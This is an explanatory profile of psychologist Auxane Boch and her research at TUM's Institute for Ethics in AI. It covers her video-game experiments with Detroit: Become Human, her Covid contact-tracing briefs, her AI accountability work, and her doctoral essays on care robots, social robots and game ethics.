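# Auxane Boch: from psychology to AI ethics research at the Technical University of Munich

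## How did a psychologist come to work on AI ethics?

Auxane Boch is a psychologist, trained in France, Ireland and Germany, who studies how chatbots, social robots and video games affect their users, and what those effects mean for the ethics and regulation of these technologies. She received her doctorate from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) in 2025 and is now Associate Research Director of its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI). *Dr. Auxane Boch*, a short biography on the website of Bavaria's innovation agency, Bayern Innovativ, describes her as a "cyberpsychologist", someone who studies how people think, feel and behave when they use digital technology. Her own research began, more or less, with the question of whether playing a video game character for half an hour changes what the player believes afterwards.

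Boch's first degree was a BSc in psychology at Université Savoie Mont Blanc, in the French Alps. She then moved to Ireland for an MSc in cyberpsychology at the Institute of Art, Design and Technology in Dún Laoghaire. She lists both degrees, without years, in *WAILabs Psych Corner*, a post for an initiative of the network Women in AI. Her master's project must have been under way before July 2020, because she presented work from it at a conference that month. She began her doctorate in August 2020, according to her October 2025 interview with the science service of the French embassy in Germany, *Série Femmes, filles et sciences #10* (Ambassade de France en Allemagne, 2025).

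### Playing an android

Dean McDonnell supervised Boch's master's project, according to *Auxane Boch*, a Université Laval profile written when she was a doctoral candidate. She was interested in whether games can provide what she calls "social education", for example by helping people unlearn racism or understand those unlike themselves. For the project, she chose *Detroit: Become Human*, a 2018 game by the French studio Quantic Dream.

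The story takes place in 2038. Lifelike androids do the housework and look after children, many people have lost their jobs to them, and the public is divided about it. The player controls three androids in turn. One, Kara, keeps house for an unemployed and violent drug user named Todd and his eight-year-old daughter, Alice. One night Todd tries to hurt the girl, and the player can have Kara break with her programming, protect Alice and run away with her.

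In a paper that forms part of her doctoral thesis, Boch (2025), *From Pixels to Principles*, Boch and her co-authors later explained why they used this game. Players tend to conform to the character they control, which Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson named the Proteus effect in 2007. The effect should be strong in *Detroit* because Kara is likeable, the player shapes her personality, and the player's moral choices have visible consequences later in the story. The paper also draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that moral judgement starts as a gut feeling and that reasons come afterwards. If Haidt is right, taking someone else's point of view might shift an attitude by giving people a chance to reflect on their initial feeling.

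The general idea had some experimental support. Boch and her co-authors cite a 2010 study by Tobias Greitemeyer and Silvia Osswald in which participants played *Lemmings*, a game about steering small creatures out of danger. Afterwards, participants were more willing to help an experimenter pick up pencils and more likely to step in when they saw a woman being harassed. It was an open question whether a game could affect attitudes towards machines in a similar way.

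Boch and McDonnell took it up in "Becoming More Human: Changing Beliefs Through Cognitive Empathy in Video Games", which they presented in July 2020 at the conference of PsyPAG, a British association of psychology postgraduates. Cognitive empathy means working out what another person thinks or feels, rather than sharing the feeling. The detailed results come from the thesis, which contains an experiment on 35 IADT students that used the same game and lists McDonnell among its co-authors. Boch does not label this experiment as her master's study, but it is very probably the work presented in 2020, because the college, the game and the co-author all match.

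The students answered five questions about androids and technology, played two of Kara's chapters for at least 15 minutes, and answered the same questions again. Each "yes" scored 2 points, "don't know" 1 and "no" 0, with the scoring reversed for a question on whether technology could threaten mankind. The students were randomly assigned to two groups, each with a balance of men and women. The 18 students in the experimental group played a chapter in which Kara confronts the question of machine consciousness. The 17 in the control group also played as Kara but did not see that chapter.

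Three of the five answers barely moved. The students were no more or less willing to have a relationship with a humanlike android or to let a machine operate on them in an emergency, and they saw technology as just as much of a threat as before. The other two answers did change:

| Question | Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you let an android take care of your children? | Experimental | 0.78 | 1.39 |
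| | Control | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Could machines one day develop consciousness? | Experimental | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| | Control | 1.12 | 1.35 |

Kara looks after a child in every student's version of the game, and the students as a whole went from leaning towards "no" on childcare to roughly the middle of the scale. Only the experimental group saw the chapter on consciousness, and only that group's beliefs on the subject changed by a statistically significant amount. Boch and her co-authors conclude that a game shifts beliefs only on the themes it dramatises.

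The evidence does not support the second half of that argument. The paper does not give the control group's averages for the consciousness question, but they can be calculated from the figures for all 35 students and the 18 in the experimental group, and are shown in the last row of the table. Both groups gained exactly four points in total. The change was statistically significant in only one group, but that does not show that the groups differed. So the special chapter does not seem to have changed beliefs about consciousness any more than the rest of the game did.

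The childcare result is stronger. It appeared in both groups, and the probability of seeing so large a change by chance alone was below 0.001. For the consciousness result, that probability was 0.019, which would miss the 0.01 threshold set by the usual correction for testing five questions at once. But because every student played *Detroit*, with no comparison group playing an unrelated game or no game, even the childcare result makes it hard to separate the effect of Kara's story from the effect of answering the same questionnaire twice within the hour.

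The conference title also mentions empathy, and the experimental group did report a closer emotional connection with Kara, 3.74 on a five-point scale against 3.05 in the control group. Linking empathy to the changed answers would require evidence that the students who felt closest to her were also the ones who changed theirs, and the paper has no such test. Boch and her co-authors concede other weaknesses: the sample was small, some students played for 15 minutes and others for 35, and the five questions came from a survey that the game's designers had written as a bonus feature. As a master's project, it was a reasonable first try at a hard question. Boch's thesis also includes a second experiment based on the game, this time with an android in virtual reality.

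### From games to robots

In the 2025 interview, Boch traces her interest in AI to this project. Playing androids led her to ask how technologies affect people morally. She first asked this about games, then realised she could have much the same conversation about robots. "The robot became my entry point", she told the Ambassade de France en Allemagne.

Boch's move from games to robots took her from what her thesis later called interactive systems to what it called interactional systems. An interactive system is a digital environment that people act on, such as a video game. Interactional systems simulate social exchange, as a chatbot does in conversation. They include social robots, which interact with people through speech, gesture or displayed emotion, for example to keep a patient with dementia company. (In a 2023 paper, Boch and her colleagues borrowed a wider definition of social robots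 from the researchers Fox and Gambino, which also includes characters that exist only on a screen.) The thesis uses "interactional technologies" as the umbrella term for both kinds of system.

The distinction matters to a psychologist because the two kinds of system affect people differently. A game affects its player through immersion and choice, whereas a chatbot or robot behaves like a social partner, which the user may start to trust or grow attached to. The categories overlap, and Boch's example is the western game *Red Dead Redemption 2* with AI-powered characters. In her post for Women in AI, she also classes video games as "interactional systems". *Detroit* also mixes the two, as an interactive system with a story about interactional ones. Boch had spent her master's watching students play as a robot nanny, so moving on to real robots was a small step.

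### Munich

The IEAI was barely a year old when she joined. TUM founded it in 2019 and, according to TUM (2019), formally opened it on 7 October. Its director, Christoph Lütge, has degrees in business informatics and philosophy and has held TUM's Peter Löscher Chair of Business Ethics since 2010.

Facebook provided the initial funding of $7.5 million over five years, as Quiñonero Candela (2019) announced for the company in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*. Julia Powles, a scholar of technology law, objected that many of the hardest ethical problems in AI lay with Facebook itself. She told Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new...*, that funding research that helps to insulate its business was "smart strategy", but she questioned whether it was ethical. Lütge answered in Times Higher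 Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019) that written terms left the institute "entirely free" in its research and that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. Bavaria's science ministry also ruled out any influence by the company, but it was relying on TUM's word and acknowledged in a paper of the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, that it did not have the text of the contract.

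Boch may have been at the institute slightly before her doctorate began. Université Laval lists an IEAI brief on contact-tracing apps, from June 2020, among her work. But the entry names no authors, so it doesn't show that she wrote the brief or was in Munich by then, and August 2020 remains the safer date for her arrival. Her first projects there were on technology related to the Covid-19 pandemic, and she worked on them alongside a doctorate on the ethics of social robots. The same profile names two supervisors for the doctorate, Lütge and Nadia Naffi of Université Laval in Quebec, but TUM's library record for the completed thesis lists only Lütge. The record places the thesis at his business ethics chair in the School of Management and gives its subject as psychology.

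By Boch's account, a psychologist was an odd fit in AI ethics when she started. She told the Ambassade de France en Allemagne that "everyone was talking about bias", often without a clear idea of what the word meant. She came to think that fairness depends on who builds a system as well as on the data that go into it. She gives the example of the Schufa, the German credit-scoring system that can decide whether someone gets a flat or a loan. If an AI ran it, the system might rate a 50-year-old woman with three six-month gaps in her working life as an unreliable worker, where a person would guess that she had taken maternity leave.

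Boch recalls that some researchers dismissed her work as irrelevant, saying, "Psychology doesn't matter – what matters is the data." A year later ChatGPT was widely used, and the effect of such systems on people's thinking and decisions was suddenly considered an important question. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the remark probably dates from 2021 or 2022.

This is her own recollection, some three years after the event. She names nobody, and the story reflects rather well on her. Her Université Laval profile does support the order of events. Its latest dated entry is from August 2021, and it already gives social robots as the subject of her doctorate, so she was working on machines that talk before ChatGPT made them fashionable. It is less clear how widely her colleagues shared the low opinion of psychology. Boch also says that being a psychologist gave her more credibility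 in Germany than it would have in France, where, in her view, people do not really count psychologists as scientists. Engineers in Munich soon found that they could talk to her about cognitive systems.

Boch's work at an ethics institute differs from a philosopher's. She calls her approach "much more descriptive and less normative", meaning that she mostly studies how a technology affects people and spends less time arguing about what is right or wrong. Katie Evans, a Sorbonne philosopher who works with Boch and was interviewed alongside her, described how the two kinds of work complement each other. Evans might judge that some use of a technology is morally wrong because it harms people, but she needs empirical studies to show that the harm is real and how it comes about. Without them, she has much less to offer a policymaker.

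## What did she research and say in public before the doctorate was finished?

Boch's first work in Munich was about the pandemic. In the spring of 2020, governments were rushing out apps to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19, and the IEAI wanted to know why these apps differed so much between countries. She later worked on social robots and on who should be held responsible for the harm an AI system does, and gave a long interview about responsible AI. Her work often returned to the question of why people in one country accept a technology that people elsewhere reject.

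### Contact tracing and culture

The Covid-19 work began with IEAI's *Ethics and the Use of AI-based Tracing Tools* (2020), a research brief, or short paper for readers outside academia. Most of the apps it covers used Bluetooth. Each phone broadcast a code that changed several times a day, and nearby phones stored the code along with the signal strength, which roughly indicated distance. If a user reported a positive test, other phones could check whether they had stored any of that person's codes. Centralised systems collected the data on a server that worked out who was at risk, while decentralised systems kept the data on people's phones unless they chose to share it. Some countries tracked location alongside Bluetooth or instead of it.

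The IEAI compared ten countries on political openness, measured by 2018 governance scores, and on how much their governments had already used tracking technology. The table lists each country's openness score and type of app.

| Country | Openness score | Data storage | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1.70 | Centralised | Location and Bluetooth |
| Australia | 1.43 | Centralised | Bluetooth |
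| Germany | 1.42 | Decentralised | Bluetooth |
| Italy | 1.05 | Decentralised | Bluetooth |
| South Korea | 0.79 | Centralised | Location |
| Israel | 0.65 | Decentralised | Location |
| Singapore | −0.06 | Centralised | Bluetooth |
| Russia | −1.06 | Centralised | Location |
| Qatar | −1.20 | Centralised | Location and Bluetooth |
| China | −1.44 | Centralised | Location |

The IEAI concluded that a country's choice of technology was related to its form of government and its history of surveillance. The table supports this only for the three least open countries, which all used location data and a central server. The four most open countries split evenly on storage. Norway, which had the highest score, suspended the rollout of its app after Amnesty International called it "one of the most alarming mass surveillance tools". The comparison also can't separate form of government from history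 of surveillance, because the less open countries in the sample nearly always had more experience of surveillance.

Governments also tracked people without apps. Israel's security agency, Shin Bet, was tracing phones with a system it had built for counterterrorism, so the country's tracking was more intrusive than it looks in the table. South Korea used card payments and camera footage, and published the movements of infected people. One government text message gave a man's age and home district and said he had caught the virus from the instructor of a class on sexual harassment. People became afraid to get tested, and the government promised to share such details only as a last resort.

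That episode is good evidence for the brief's main ethical argument, that privacy and public health need not conflict. A voluntary app works only if many people install it, and they are unlikely to do so if they distrust it. The IEAI organised its questions about the apps under five principles from AI4People, a 2018 framework that Lütge co-wrote: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, be fair, and make the system understandable. Fairness was a particular problem, since the elderly and the homeless were less likely to own a smartphone and more likely to fall seriously ill. Germany had published its app's code, but it was too early to tell whether this openness had persuaded more people to install it.

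The brief led to a longer study, run by Lütge and Caitlin Corrigan of the IEAI, with Boch as the researcher. The institute's annual report for 2020 (IEAI, 2022) describes the plan, which was to carry out case studies of China, Germany, Rwanda, Brazil and Israel using existing surveys and statistics and interviews with experts. In the team's model, acceptance of an intrusive technology depended on trust in the government and trust in the technology itself. Trust in government might depend on past experience and on how fairly and openly officials behaved, and trust in technology on whether a system was reliable and its workings clear.

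Boch's next brief on the subject, "Culture is 'Tight' with Technology Adoption", came out in August 2021. The title refers to a distinction that the psychologist Michele Gelfand popularized. A tight culture has strict norms and punishes people who break them, while a loose one is more permissive. In *The relationship between cultural tightness–looseness and COVID-19*, Gelfand and her colleagues compared countries' cases and deaths up to October 2020. Tight cultures had fewer of both, according to the University of Maryland's *'Tight' cultures had fewer cases, deaths from COVID-19, new Gelfand research shows*. Gelfand's example was Taiwan, where people kept their distance and wore masks voluntarily, and the economy never had to shut down entirely.

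The August brief extended the idea from infections to surveillance. IEAI's *Research Brief August 2021 Out Now* (2021) cautiously introduces it as a discussion of factors that "might have played a role" in whether countries accepted the technology, and of how the ethics of surveillance depend on culture and politics. The caution is sensible because Gelfand's result is about illness, and people who willingly wear a mask may still not want the state to have their phone records. Tightness is also different from the political openness in the 2020 comparison, since a democracy such as Taiwan can have strict norms.

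Boch continued this research on a fellowship from TUM's International AI Future Lab, in a group working on AI for Earth observation. According to Université Laval, Mrinalini Kochupillai supervised her and Anna Kruspe worked with them. In another project, the IEAI worked with the Alioune Diop University of Bambey and the Virtual University of Senegal to study what Senegalese universities could learn from the pandemic about moving their teaching and administration online. The French Development Agency, Expertise France and New York University's GovLab funded the project through a competition called the Data4COVID19 Africa Challenge.

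By then Boch was also writing about the subject of her doctorate. *A Robotic New Hope*, a brief from April 2021, introduces social robots designed to provide services to people and assesses the ethical questions that their designers and regulators should consider. She discussed the subject on several podcasts too. She also continued to work on games, and in July 2021 she, McDonnell and Lütge presented a conference paper on representing people whom games usually leave out.

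### Who answers for an AI system?

In January 2022, TUM announced that the Japanese technology company Fujitsu would support the IEAI's work on the transparency and accountability of AI (TUM, 2022). Boch worked on the project with Ellen Hohma, also of the IEAI, and Rainer Trauth, an automotive engineer at TUM. They began with self-driving cars. TUM's *Towards an Accountability Framework for AI Systems* lists their questions, most of which were about whether a car that can explain its decisions is easier to accept and use, how to build in such explanations, and how the explanations affect who is responsible.

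After an accident, people want to know the cause and, if somebody was at fault, to hear a justification or see a punishment. Hohma, Boch and colleagues (2023) discuss the "culpability gap" that this desire can create in *Investigating accountability for Artificial Intelligence through risk governance*. If nobody can reconstruct why a car braked too late, it is hard to say whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the driver is at fault. In *Towards an Accountability Framework for AI*, Boch, Hohma and Trauth (2022) found that applying existing accountability guidelines to AI would take more work, particularly on what society expects.

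IEAI's *March Workshop Outcomes* (2022) lists three parts to the team's answer: risk assessment, risk management and responsibility assessment. A company works out what could go wrong, decides what to do about it, and settles whose job that is. The team also used Cambridge Dictionary definitions to distinguish responsibility, a duty to deal with something, from accountability, which includes being able to give a satisfactory reason for what you did. For instance, an engineer might be responsible for testing a model and accountable for explaining later why she let it pass.

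The researchers tried out their ideas on practitioners. At one workshop, IEAI had groups of experts look for practical risks in cases from healthcare, finance and autonomous driving. The first year produced the concept. When IEAI extended the project, it said the people building AI still seemed to lack concrete strategies, so the second year was meant to bring the concept closer to practice.

Boch explained the resulting steps to Louis Bouchard in *Responsible AI*, episode 20 of his What's AI podcast. She called them a "starter pack" that any company could use, whatever its sector or type of model. She said a company should first check the laws of its sector and region, and set measurable goals before starting on the model. It should also know where its data come from, try to remove bias, and ask whether the remaining bias is acceptable. Boch admitted that some of this was imprecise. She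 said that telling a company to look up the law sounds almost too obvious to write down, but that it belongs at the beginning of the process.

The interview almost certainly dates from the summer of 2023. Boch said that a white paper with these steps would appear "in the coming days", and IEAI's *"Towards an Accountability Framework for Artificial Intelligence Systems" White Paper* gives August as the publication month. It can't have been August 2022, because Bouchard complained about the flood of ChatGPT videos, and August 2024 is very unlikely, because Boch spoke of the EU's AI Act as still to come.

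### Her view of responsible AI

Boch told Bouchard that the goal of responsible AI is a system that complies with the law, fits its users' values and does not do too much damage to the environment. She described AI governance as the steps a company takes to build one. Strictly speaking, she thinks, only the people who make and use AI can be responsible, because AI "is not a person nor a legal person". This fits the accountability project, where the difficulty was identifying which person was responsible.

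She sorts the effects of a system into three layers: the user, the user's community, and society. Her example is an AI that uses a lot of electricity. The user gets a large bill, the neighbourhood may have a shortage, and the environment suffers. In her experience, developers often miss such effects because nobody taught them to look beyond technical faults, so she wants engineers and computer scientists to take ethics classes. She also thinks companies should ask the public whether it wants a product before they build it, and should listen if an intern has a bad feeling about it.

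She was less certain about regulation. She called the United States the "wild west", where companies release a product first and adapt later, and preferred the European habit of setting rules early. But she did not want governments to do everything, and favoured a general legal framework with the details left to standards and certification from bodies such as ISO, the international standards organisation, and IEEE, the engineers' association. She also had some faith in self-regulation, pointing out that the companies at the Fujitsu workshops attended voluntarily and were keen to learn.

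That is weak evidence about companies in general, since those that volunteer for an ethics workshop are likely to be the ones that care. The firms she met as a consultant are weak evidence for the same reason. Boch advised companies on responsible AI alongside her university post, and told Bouchard that they always came to her with the best intentions. No law required them to come. "What you're forced to have is a lawyer, not an ethicist," she said. She would ask what a product was for and whom it would affect, look up research on similar tools, including ones without AI, and then discuss the trade-offs with several people at the company. Her consulting gave her a commercial interest in persuading firms that they needed ethical advice, though she told start-ups that they could do the work themselves if they had the time.

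Her sharpest doubts were about chatbots for mental health. She said there were no proper standards for them and that a company might employ one psychologist but no psychiatrist. She wanted to know whether anyone tested the bots after release, whether patients were safe, and whether the companies were allowed to have patients at all. She thought the developers meant well, but was "very unsure" that unsupervised bots would do good in the long term. She offered no data for this, so her comments are best read as a psychologist's professional concern about products that had skipped checks that are standard in her field.

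She was more relaxed about AI in education, where she preferred to judge most systems case by case, though she understood why others wanted to treat any system that affects children as high-risk, since children are vulnerable. How a system is used matters a lot to her. For example, an AI can score a clinical personality test quickly and accurately, but an employer who uses it to choose staff learns far too much about the applicants' health.

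### Culture and human rights

Boch's most contestable claim is that what counts as responsible AI depends on culture. She told Bouchard that Europeans reject facial recognition for policing and "social credit" systems that score citizens on their behaviour, but that some other countries accept them. She therefore doubts that one approach would suit the whole world. Yet in the same interview she named assessments of fundamental rights as a step towards responsible AI, and said that "fundamental rights" was just EU jargon for human rights. Human rights are supposed to belong to everyone, so if a scoring system violates them in Munich, it is hard to see why it would not also violate them in a country that accepts it.

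Part of the conflict disappears if her claim is about what people accept, which certainly varies and is what a psychologist with a mostly descriptive approach would study. Culture can also affect how to protect a right. For example, a consent form that works in Germany may be useless where few people can read it. But Boch seems to be claiming more than this, because she says that the meaning of hurting others is culturally defined, except for physical harm. That exception doesn't cover privacy or discrimination, which also fall under human rights and are the subject of most arguments about AI.

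The Covid-19 research gives another reason for doubt. Qatar made its tracing app compulsory, and in China people needed theirs to enter certain public places, so the number of users is weak evidence of what either culture accepts. South Koreans had lived with extensive surveillance for years, but many were still upset when it exposed their private lives. Europe does not have a single view of facial recognition either. During negotiations over the AI Act, the European Parliament wanted to ban the police from using it live in public places, but national governments insisted on exceptions.

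The governments got most of what they wanted. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. It prohibits social scoring, as Boch expected, but lets the police use live facial recognition for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. It also requires the fundamental rights assessments she mentioned from public bodies and some private companies that deploy high-risk systems. All of the Act's duties fall on people and organisations, never on the AI. Constantino's *Accountable AI* likewise argues that accountability has to cover both those who develop a system and those who deploy it, and that the Act's rules on human oversight are part of this.

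Boch's preferred mix of law and standards also resembles the Act's final design. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet those requirements. The rules for most of these systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were late.

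On education, lawmakers chose something between her case-by-case approach and a blanket rule. AI used to decide admissions, mark students' work or watch for cheating generally counts as high-risk, while a vocabulary trainer normally doesn't. The Act has no such category for mental-health chatbots. A chatbot that qualifies as a medical device may face strict checks, but a developer who sells a very similar one as a friendly companion can avoid most of them, as long as it doesn't manipulate users and they know they are talking to a machine.

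## What does her doctoral thesis argue, and on what evidence?

Boch submitted *From Pixels to Principles* on 21 March 2025, and TUM's School of Management accepted it on 15 June. Lütge and Jochen Hartmann examined the thesis, which earned her the degree of Dr. rer. pol., a German doctorate in economics and social sciences. The plan had changed since the Université Laval profile. Boch thanks Hartmann, not Nadia Naffi, as her second supervisor, and she covers video games as well as social robots.

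The thesis consists of four co-authored essays and about thirty pages in which Boch explains what connects them. Three of the essays review other people's research and argue from it, and the fourth reports new experiments.

### The missing definition of harm

Boch starts with moral panics. After the Columbine shooting in 1999, many people blamed games such as *Doom*, although by one count only 4 of 33 school shooters between 1980 and 2014 were fans of video games. She expects AI to cause similar panics, especially where nobody has worked out what the psychological harm would be.

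Official texts on AI mention psychological harm. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation urges states to study the psychological effects of AI on children, the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance warns against preventable psychological harm, and the EU's AI Act covers subconscious manipulation. But Boch argues that none of them defines this harm precisely or explains how to measure it. She thinks psychologists can supply what is missing. For example, many ethical frameworks require AI systems to be explainable, and a psychologist can find out how much of an explanation people take in before it overwhelms them.

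Boch also sets out the branches of psychology that a developer might need. Clinical psychologists know about mental illness, social psychologists about isolation and group behaviour, and developmental psychologists about what suits a child of a given age. This helps a developer decide whom to ask, but it doesn't help much if the experts disagree. Boch lists the kinds of change that matter, in emotional well-being, social life, thinking and development, but she doesn't define harm herself or set a threshold at which a change becomes harmful.

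### Care robots and dependence

The first essay, "Beyond the Metal Flesh", came out in the journal *Robotics* in August 2023. Boch wrote it with Seamus Ryan of Trinity College Dublin and her TUM colleagues Alexander Kriebitz, Lameck Mbangula Amugongo and Lütge. It is about care robots, which assist or partly replace the human caregivers of vulnerable people.

The essay merges the principles of medical ethics with those of AI4People, the framework behind the IEAI's contact-tracing brief. The two share four principles, including doing good and respecting autonomy, and AI4People adds explainability. In medicine, doing good means helping the individual patient, but in AI ethics it can also mean saving money for a whole health system. A robot that let a nursing home cut its staff might therefore count as good in AI ethics but bad in medicine. Boch and her co-authors argue that benefits to anyone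 else must not make the patient's care worse.

That leaves three trade-offs: patients' interests against profit, privacy against a robot's need for data, and autonomy against dependence. Psychology matters most in the last. The case for robots is that human carers can't meet the continuous demand for care, and some abuse their patients. A robot might also help an old person live at home longer.

A patient who finds the robot reliable may come to depend on it too much. Boch and her co-authors cite research suggesting that people follow instructions more readily from robots than from other people. This could help a patient stick to a difficult treatment, but it could also lead her to accept things she would otherwise refuse, especially if she has no one to discuss them with. She might also grow fond of the robot and refuse to give it up, even if it threatened her privacy or no longer helped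 her.

Their answer relies mainly on consent. The patient, or her family if she cannot decide, should learn about the risks before agreeing. Staff should check that she understands, keep her informed afterwards, and let her stop using the robot at any time. Everyone involved should also agree in advance on how to use it. When autonomy and safety conflict, the authors lean towards safety, because some patients say they would accept limits on their autonomy to stay safe.

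A right to switch the robot off is sensible, but it doesn't fully address the danger they describe, which is that a patient may no longer want to switch it off. Someone else would then have to notice the problem, and the essay doesn't specify who, or what they could do if the patient objected.

The essay is also unclear about what autonomy means. It defines autonomy partly as the ability to live independently, but in her introductory chapters, written later, Boch warns that autonomy "should not be confused with independence" and is about acting on one's own values. The later definition is better, and it changes the trade-off. A robot that helps a woman wash and dress makes her less dependent on her carers, but if it also decides when she gets up and whom she calls, she may be more independent and less autonomous.

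### What social robots do to people

Boch wrote the second essay, "Human-Robot Dynamics" (2025), with Bethany Thomas, a psychologist at Edge Hill University in England. It reviews research on how people respond to social robots and discusses several ethical controversies. Most of these begin with anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to nonhuman things. It takes very little to trigger this habit. In an experiment that Boch and Thomas cite, Kate Darling and her colleagues asked people to hit a small robotic toy with a mallet. People hesitated significantly longer if the toy had a name and a backstory.

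Deception is the controversy with the most direct evidence. A robot that smiles and sounds concerned appears to have feelings it doesn't have. Van Maris and colleagues (2020) studied older adults with a robot that displayed emotion. They found that participants saw the robot as a social being, and that those who became more attached to it were more easily deceived. But the participants who thought the robot was deceptive found its company more pleasant, which makes it harder to say that the deception hurt them.

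Robots can also influence the decisions of people who are not attached to them. In a laboratory study by Hanoch and colleagues (2021), people took more risks when a robot encouraged them to.

The research on attachment is thinner than Boch and Thomas make it sound. They describe a study by Dziergwa and colleagues (2018) in which three people, one for each attachment style, lived with a robot called EMYS for ten days. The securely attached participant, who generally trusted others, enjoyed it most. The anxiously attached participant was upset by its faults, and the avoidant participant, who kept a distance from others, used it only for practical things. Boch and Thomas write that this "confirms" that robots need to suit different attachment styles. But with only one participant per style, any difference between the styles could just be a difference between individuals.

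A larger question is whether robots will dehumanise relationships. The sociologist Sherry Turkle worries that people will get used to undemanding robots and lose patience with friends and family. Darling suggests that people might become less empathetic if they spend time with machines that don't react realistically. Boch and Thomas are suitably cautious, saying that the debate is still mostly philosophical and that nobody has properly tested sex robots as therapy either.

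The last controversy is violence towards robots. Yamada and colleagues (2023) found that children's abuse of robots could progress from mild to physical to serious, and that it got worse when other children joined in, though most children never went beyond the mild stage. Darling thinks such behaviour might carry over to people or animals, and Boch and Thomas support her view with Albert Bandura's social learning theory, which holds that people learn behaviour by watching others and seeing what goes unpunished.

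However, researchers have used the same theory to predict that violent video games make players aggressive, and in the next essay Boch and her co-authors report that this link is "weak at best". Hitting a physical robot may differ from shooting a character on a screen, but the theory's record with games is a good reason not to assume that cruelty to robots spreads. Boch and Thomas concede that nobody knows whether such cruelty encourages violence or provides a harmless outlet.

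### Video games

The third essay, "Introduction to Video Games Ethics", is a chapter in a 2024 handbook of AI ethics. Boch wrote it with Thomas, Vanissa Wanick and Cacie Clifford. It is the most favourable of the four essays towards the technology it discusses. It reports that action games can improve attention, that puzzle games can train problem-solving, and that children in two Finnish daycare centres got better at understanding emotions after playing a cooperative game called *Emotion Detectives*.

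Some of these benefits are narrower than the chapter implies. One of its main sources on thinking skills, a meta-analysis of twenty experiments by Toril and colleagues (2014), dealt with older adults, but the chapter applies it to players in general. The chapter also cites Johannes and colleagues (2021), who used game companies' records of playing time for two popular games and found that people who played more felt slightly better. This is good evidence against the idea that long hours of play usually make people miserable, but it doesn't show that the games made anyone happier, since people in a good mood may play more.

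Boch and her co-authors are more critical of how games make money. A loot box is a virtual package that a player pays to open without knowing what is inside. Zendle and colleagues (2020) found that at least 70% of players on the platform Steam played games that contained them. Boch and her co-authors compare loot boxes to gambling and explain how timing can make such offers harder to resist. According to the theory of ego depletion, self-control runs down with use, so a player who has just finished a long fight is more likely to buy something on impulse.

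The theory of ego depletion was already in doubt when the chapter appeared. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly tried to reproduce its basic effect and found almost no effect. This weakens the chapter's explanation of why the timing of an offer matters, and a regulator would need better evidence before banning offers after a hard level. Loot boxes may still be harmful, because the comparison with gambling doesn't depend on ego depletion.

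The findings on stereotypes are surprisingly reassuring. Lindner and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned women to play *Tomb Raider* with a more or less sexualised heroine, and found no significant effect on how the women felt about their bodies or treated other women. Beck and Rose (2018) compared players of *Grand Theft Auto*, in which players can commit sexual violence, with players of an American football game. Six months later, the *Grand Theft Auto* group believed fewer myths about rape than before. A meta-analysis by Ferguson and colleagues (2022) also found no link between sexualised games and sexist attitudes.

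Boch and her co-authors nevertheless want games to represent women better. They have other reasons, including the harassment of women in the Gamergate campaign and the sexist culture at the games company Activision Blizzard. They also cite a review of 62 studies that found games can either strengthen or weaken cultural stereotypes, depending on how they portray people.

### Playing with morality

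"Playing with Morality", the fourth essay, returns to *Detroit: Become Human*. Boch wrote it with B. Jackson, Dean McDonnell, Gray Atherton, M. Belyk and Liam Cross, and the thesis lists it as under review. The paper reports two experiments. The first is the study of 35 students that probably began as her master's project.

In the second experiment, participants also met an AI agent in virtual reality, so the researchers could observe how people behaved towards an artificial character as well as ask what they thought of one. This improves on the first experiment's questionnaire, because people can guess what a survey is meant to measure more easily than which detail of their behaviour the researchers are watching.

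Summing up both experiments, Boch says that playing as an android in morally difficult situations made people feel closer to AI characters, think better of AI as a possible companion, and be more willing to hold AI agents morally responsible. The companionship finding presumably comes from the second experiment, because the students in the first were no more willing than before to have a relationship with an android.

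Boch concludes that story-driven games could help the public think more critically about AI, but a change in attitudes isn't enough to show this. *Detroit* is told from the androids' side, and players who come away liking androids more may have thought critically or may just have been charmed by Kara. To find out which, the researchers would need to test whether playing helped them give better reasons for their views or see the other side more clearly.

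The finding on responsibility is especially awkward given Boch's own views. In her 2023 interview with Bouchard, she said only people can be responsible for what an AI does. In "Human-Robot Dynamics", Boch and Thomas warn that users may hand over their own moral responsibility to robots, and want the final responsibility to stay with humans. If she is right, the game made its players' views on responsibility worse.

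### From findings to rules

Boch describes two ways of connecting psychology with ethics. The deductive way applies accepted principles to a case, as in the care robot essay's discussion of what respect for autonomy requires of a robot. The inductive way derives guidelines from observed effects, and her example is the essay on social robots. In her view, the chapter on games and the experiments with *Detroit* combine the two.

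In practice, Boch and Thomas also borrow the values in their inductive essay, basing its ethical guidelines on four principles from the EU's expert group on AI: respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They then use psychology to make these principles more concrete. For instance, they say a robot should regularly remind users of what it can't do, limit how long people spend with it, and shut down if someone abuses it.

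Boch and Thomas seem to have needed such principles, because their findings support conflicting recommendations. People find feminine robots more likeable, so they recommend them for social tasks, but a few pages later they recommend robots without a gender, to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. They also want robots to display feelings because users enjoy it, but to limit these displays so that users don't become dependent. More research on what people like would not resolve either conflict, because a designer has to decide whether being liked matters more than avoiding stereotypes or dependence.

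Their advice on mistakes has the same problem. Cameron and colleagues (2021) showed 326 people a robot guide that made an error. People thought the robot more capable if it explained how it would fix the error, but they liked it more and were keener to use it if it apologised. Boch and Thomas therefore favour apologies. That is good advice for a company that wants people to keep using its robot, but if the robot makes a lot of mistakes, its users might be better off liking it less.

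The chapter on games distinguishes descriptive morality, the code a group or person actually follows, from normative morality, the code all rational people would accept under certain conditions. Boch and her co-authors say that psychologists study the descriptive kind, which fits how she described her work to the Ambassade de France en Allemagne when contrasting it with that of the philosopher Katie Evans. But the thesis goes beyond description. The care robot essay calls itself "normative research", and the essay on social robots ends with a long list of things designers should do.

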